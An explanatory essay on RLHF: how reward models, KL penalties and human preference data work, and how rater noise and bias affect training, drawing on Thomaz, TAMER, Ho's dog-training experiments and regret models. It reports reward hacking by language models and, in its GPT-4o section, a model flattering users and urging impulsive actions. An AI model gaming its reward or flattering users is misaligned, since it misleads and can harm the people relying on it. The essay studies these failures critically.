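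The RL problem for a language model is much simpler than Sophie's. The whole answer counts as one action and usually gets one score, and then the episode ends. The model can't collect more praise by repeating a loop of actions, and there is no later reward to discount. Raising the scores of two answers equally also leaves the difference between them unchanged, even if one answer is longer, because the reward model scores each answer as a whole.

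But the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model can learn to write answers that score well without being good. Developers usually discourage this by maximizing

predicted reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. If β is 0.1, a change that adds 0.5 to the predicted reward is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 to the divergence.

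The lesson from Pong also applies to language models. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model being trained, and that Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now combine human comparisons with two cheaper sources of reward. A program can check some answers automatically, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. A language model can judge other answers. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, and one AI judgment less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human data noisier but less biased than AI data. He recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

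Recent technical reports show that some developers have moved away from the InstructGPT recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes automatic checks for tasks that allow them. For other tasks, the developers replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which judges answers against written criteria, using only a small set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also describes automatic checks for logic and code, but the judge for open-ended tasks still learns from preference pairs, using a formula like Bradley-Terry's.

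*GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, reward models and AI judges, and uses answers by human experts as examples of style. It reports that training only on model-written answers tends to make the writing verbose and formulaic. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses no new human labels and takes its scores from an existing open reward model.

These examples all come from developers who publish their methods. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF but reveal little about how they do it. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and many companies consider their human data an important technical advantage.

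Researchers are also still debating what a preference means. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people compare an answer with what the model could have done instead, so a preference expresses regret rather than a fixed reward. This is close to the interpretation of praise used in COACH. Their method improved results on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data, but a model of preferences can be useful for training without accurately describing how people choose.

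### Rating finished work and teaching live

Players in Sophie's Kitchen watched the agent act and could respond at any moment, while raters in RLHF usually judge finished outputs. Comparing finished outputs avoids some of the ambiguity in live feedback, because each judgment applies to the two outputs the rater was shown. TAMER has to estimate which of several recent actions the person meant.

However, the rater can no longer give guidance. Someone who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl can only wait for a clip in which she does so and then choose it. Raters may still favor a clip for where it seems to be heading, as they did in Enduro, but the program records only which clip they chose.

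Chat interfaces let raters give a little more guidance. In an early one from Anthropic, the rater talked with the model and chose between two replies. The rater could follow a long reply with "make it shorter," which might improve the next answer. But in standard RLHF that request becomes part of the next prompt, and the reward model still learns from the rater's choice between replies.

Raters also seldom see the learner change. Christiano and colleagues' contractors signed up for time slots, and different people could label the same training run. For language models, Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks and the developer handles the training. A rater working under such a contract has little chance of finding out how a choice affected the model, whereas Thomaz's players could see that their object clicks did nothing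 and stop using them.

### The citations from Thomaz to RLHF

Citations connect Thomaz's work to RLHF indirectly. When Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, they cited Thomaz and Breazeal's 2006 paper and contrasted that paper's Q-learning agent with TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues cited four papers that Thomaz wrote or co-wrote, including the one on policy shaping.

Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER and COACH but nothing by Thomaz. They said that their basic approach followed work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that TAMER and COACH were less similar to their own method. Akrour and colleagues had also learned a reward from people's preferences, but on much simpler tasks and from whole runs instead of short clips. Christiano and colleagues needed about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but less than 10 times as much human time. Their way of asking for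 comparisons closely followed that of Wilson and colleagues (2012), who had tested it only with simulated answers.

Later writers have linked Christiano and colleagues' method more closely to TAMER than the original paper did, which gives more weight to Akrour and Wilson. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, calls the method "TAMER-inspired." Lambert begins his short history of RLHF with TAMER, which he describes as one of the first papers with a similar approach.

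The literature on reward modeling does cite Thomaz's later work. When Leike and colleagues listed the kinds of feedback a person could give an agent, they cited the policy shaping paper she co-wrote as an example of feedback on actions. Three of them, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, had also worked on the 2017 paper by Christiano et al.

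## Are human inconsistency and bias errors or information?

Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent noise in human feedback is random. Christiano and colleagues attributed some of the mismatch between people's choices and their reward model to chance, assuming that 10% of answers were random. If they are right, more data should help, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Thomaz's experiments suggest that some feedback that looks mistaken is meant to tell the learner something else. A player who rewarded an empty bowl was telling Sophie to pick it up, and more rewards of that kind would only have strengthened her habit of turning left.

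Three things in human feedback can look like noise. A random error is a slip, such as pressing the wrong button. A systematic bias pushes many judgments in the same direction, as when raters give extra credit to answers that agree with them. A message is feedback meant to convey something the algorithm cannot represent, such as "pick this up next."

### What error, bias and messages do to training

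Suppose people value a correct answer 0.5 more than a flattering one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters will choose the correct answer 62% of the time. If slips then flip 30% of the labels at random, the correct answer's share falls to

0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 ≈ 0.55

The non-flattering answer is still ahead, and more labels make its lead clearer. With 100 labels, the flattering answer has about a 14% chance of getting more votes by luck. With 1,000, the chance is less than 0.1%.

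Now suppose the raters make no slips but give flattery a bonus of 1. The flattering answer then scores 0.5 higher than the better one and gets 62% of the votes. More labels make the program more likely to learn this wrong ranking.

Training can magnify the mistake. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and its developers set β to 0.1 in the KL penalty described earlier. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. The model would flatter more than 99% of the time, even though only 62% of raters preferred the flattering answer.

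Random error also weakens training, and more data doesn't fix this. If 55% of labels favor the correct answer, the estimated reward difference between the two answers is only 0.2. The same training would then produce the correct answer about 88% of the time, compared with more than 99% if the labels were accurate. If the error rate is known, a program can correct for it.

Raters can also use labels to tell the model what they want from it. A rater might choose the weaker of two answers because it is the first in which the model has shown its reasoning, and the rater wants more of that. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their responses would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

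The labels alone don't show which of these happened. If people really valued the flattering answer 0.5 more, they would produce the same 62% as the biased raters. To call the result a bias, someone has to decide on other grounds that the correct answer is the one people want, or should get.

Disagreement between raters is just as hard to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That would happen if every rater wanted the same thing but chose it only 84% of the time, or if 84% of raters always preferred one answer and 16% always preferred the other. Adding more raters wouldn't separate the two explanations, but asking the same raters again would, because those with settled opinions would repeat their answers. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a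 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, who found that raters have wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and that their judgments often differ.

### Praise as a signal of the right action

The psychologist Mark Ho and his colleagues directly tested whether people use reward as an incentive or as a message. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) first reported the task, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed the data and added experiments.

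In the first experiment, 39 people helped train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. They saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

The test was whether their feedback contained a positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that earns the dog more reward than punishment. People have to avoid such loops if they expect the dog to collect as much reward as possible, but not if they are only marking steps as right or wrong. Feedback from 36 of the 39 people contained at least one. A six-step loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20, even after the punishments.

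People didn't seem to treat physical feedback differently from verbal feedback. In a follow-up with 80 participants, half could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half could only scold or praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned. Some dogs ran standard RL algorithms. Others treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted:

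P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × P(f₁ | target) × P(f₂ | target) × …

Here a target is one complete behavior the teacher might have in mind, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the teacher's responses. For each possible target, the program calculates how likely each response would be if the teacher wanted that behavior. Praise for a step makes the targets that include it more probable, but the program doesn't treat praise as a reward to accumulate.

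People successfully taught these dogs the whole task. The reward-maximizing dogs learned to stay on the path, but they often went back and forth for more praise and didn't enter the house. Their teachers kept praising them anyway. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward at the house and punished wrong turns could train every type of dog, so the task was not the obstacle.

This is strong evidence against adding up human praise as if it were ordinary reward, but weaker evidence for Thomaz's broader idea that people use reward to say many different things. The successful dogs treated praise as a judgment of the last action, much as policy shaping does, and participants could respond only after a move, so the experiments could not have revealed guidance. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 participants rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which neither theory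 had predicted. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching the rest of the task.

When another group trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days, the average reward for the six-step loop also fell over time until it was no longer clearly above zero. Praise for correct steps faded but didn't disappear, as one would expect from COACH if people were still somewhat unsure of the dog.

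*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) explains why a learner would benefit from treating praise as information. A child who shares toys only to earn her father's praise has no reason to share when he is away. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, she can keep sharing when he isn't there. People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if the harmless one sends a message.

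### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

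regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it always acts as well as possible. Q*(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterward. The best action has zero regret because its Q*(s, a) equals V*(s).

Suppose a delivery van starts four steps from its destination and loses 1 point for each step until it arrives. In one clip it drives two steps toward the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split between them. But the first clip has no regret, while the second leaves the van six steps away, which lowers its best possible total from −4 to −8, a regret of 4. With regret in place of reward, the formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

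Regret resembles the advantage that COACH uses, but regret compares an action with the best possible behavior, so the standard doesn't rise as the learner improves.

Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of short drives, collecting 1,812 usable preferences from 50 people. On choices held back for testing, the regret formula gave the option people had chosen a geometric average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The improvement is small, and people's choices remained hard to predict. Still, some choices that look random under the summed reward formula fit the regret formula as consistent judgments about where the van is heading.

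### When a simple error model is good enough

A program can learn the right behavior even if its model of how people choose is somewhat wrong. When Knox and colleagues trained on about 180 or more preferences, the regret and summed-reward formulas both always produced nearly optimal driving. The regret formula helped mainly when there were fewer preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by summed reward. It concludes that this mistake does little harm if designers avoid one pitfall.

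However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the driving preferences solely to help the simpler, summed-reward formula. Without them, the formula produced driving worse than random. Adding data did fix this, but the researchers had to know which data the formula needed.

The choice between the two formulas matters less for ordinary chatbot training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences largely disappear when the whole answer counts as one action, but they expect the choice to matter more when language models carry out long tasks.

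Programs can also learn from quite careless raters. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, treated inconsistency between raters as a source of instability. Their method keeps predicted rewards within a narrow range and combines several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones. They tested it on simulated robots with 100 scripted raters per task. Some chose partly at random, some were short-sighted, and some gave the wrong answer up to 20% of the time. The method recovered much of the performance that an existing algorithm lost with these raters.

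But the scripted raters all worked from the same true reward and differed in how well they applied it. The test therefore supports the error view when raters share a goal, but it doesn't show what to do when their goals differ.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bias that survives into training can lead a model to flatter its users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

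OpenAI's explanation, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes in part, was that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse. The ratings were one of several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much sycophancy the ratings alone would have caused.

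More evidence of the same kind would not have helped. OpenAI reported that users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. Its release process had no test specifically for sycophancy.

Researchers had already found the same bias in preference data. Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic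 model became less willing to resolve the conflict, yet rated the model's answers higher.

This resembles the positive bias of Thomaz's players in that people give approval that the quality of the behavior doesn't justify, and a program that treats the approval as an accurate measure of quality learns the wrong thing. But some of Thomaz's players meant to help Sophie learn, while a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply may simply have enjoyed it without thinking about training.

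Because of that difference, a separate channel for encouragement can help with the players' motive, but someone who sincerely likes a flattering reply has nothing to move to another channel. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people eventually tire of flattery or see that following it has harmed them, but if they go on enjoying it, long-term satisfaction will have the same bias.

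### Changing the model, the interface or the rater

One remedy is to give the program a better model of the person. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that interpret feedback in light of the trainer's teaching strategy, since silence can mean different things from different trainers. The regret model is another example. To correct for bias, the program needs information beyond the preferences. In the flattery example, it could subtract the raters' bonus if it knew the bonus was 1, but the labels show only that the flattering answer is ahead by 0.5. Questions with known answers could help developers estimate the bonus, although raters might not favor flattery equally on questions of opinion.

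Another option is to let people give different kinds of feedback separately, as Thomaz did with guidance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest something similar for comparisons, with one set of preferences collected about outcomes and another about decisions. In their example, people can say that winning the lottery is better than losing and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A single question would mix the two judgments. However, extra questions take more time and can confuse people, as object clicks confused some of Thomaz's players.

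The third approach is to change how people give feedback so that it fits the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a delivery game like the one Knox had used, trying to get people to judge clips by either summed reward or regret. Showing people each clip's score under either formula moved their choices toward that formula. But computing these scores requires knowing the true reward, which RLHF is supposed to learn.

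They also taught people to calculate one of the scores themselves. This training, tested with 10 people in each group, made choices fit the intended formula significantly better. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, the effect carried over for summed reward but not for regret. Fatigue may explain the difference, since people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating. Their choices may also have had less room to improve, because untrained people already followed regret fairly closely.

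The easiest change was to reword the question, which the researchers tested with nine people per group. Wording affected people's choices, but in ways that were hard to predict. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly toward summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to move people toward a third formula instead moved them significantly toward regret.

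Better agreement with the formula also didn't guarantee a better reward model. After people learned to calculate summed reward, the program learned worse rewards from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the summed-reward formula, which can fit people's choices well without identifying the right reward. They nevertheless conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, which contradicts their own results. They judged most of the improvements from graphs, without a statistical test.

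Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could distinguish the two in their experiments because they had told participants what each outcome was worth. Chatbot developers don't have predefined values for each outcome. If they train raters to ignore where a conversation is heading and the labels become more consistent, they can't tell from those labels whether the training removed noise or a legitimate concern.

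The danger is greatest when raters are trained to suit the algorithm. In the second game, untrained people's choices fit regret better than trained people's choices fit summed reward. Teaching raters to use summed reward would therefore move them from the way they already judge toward a formula that is easier to compute.
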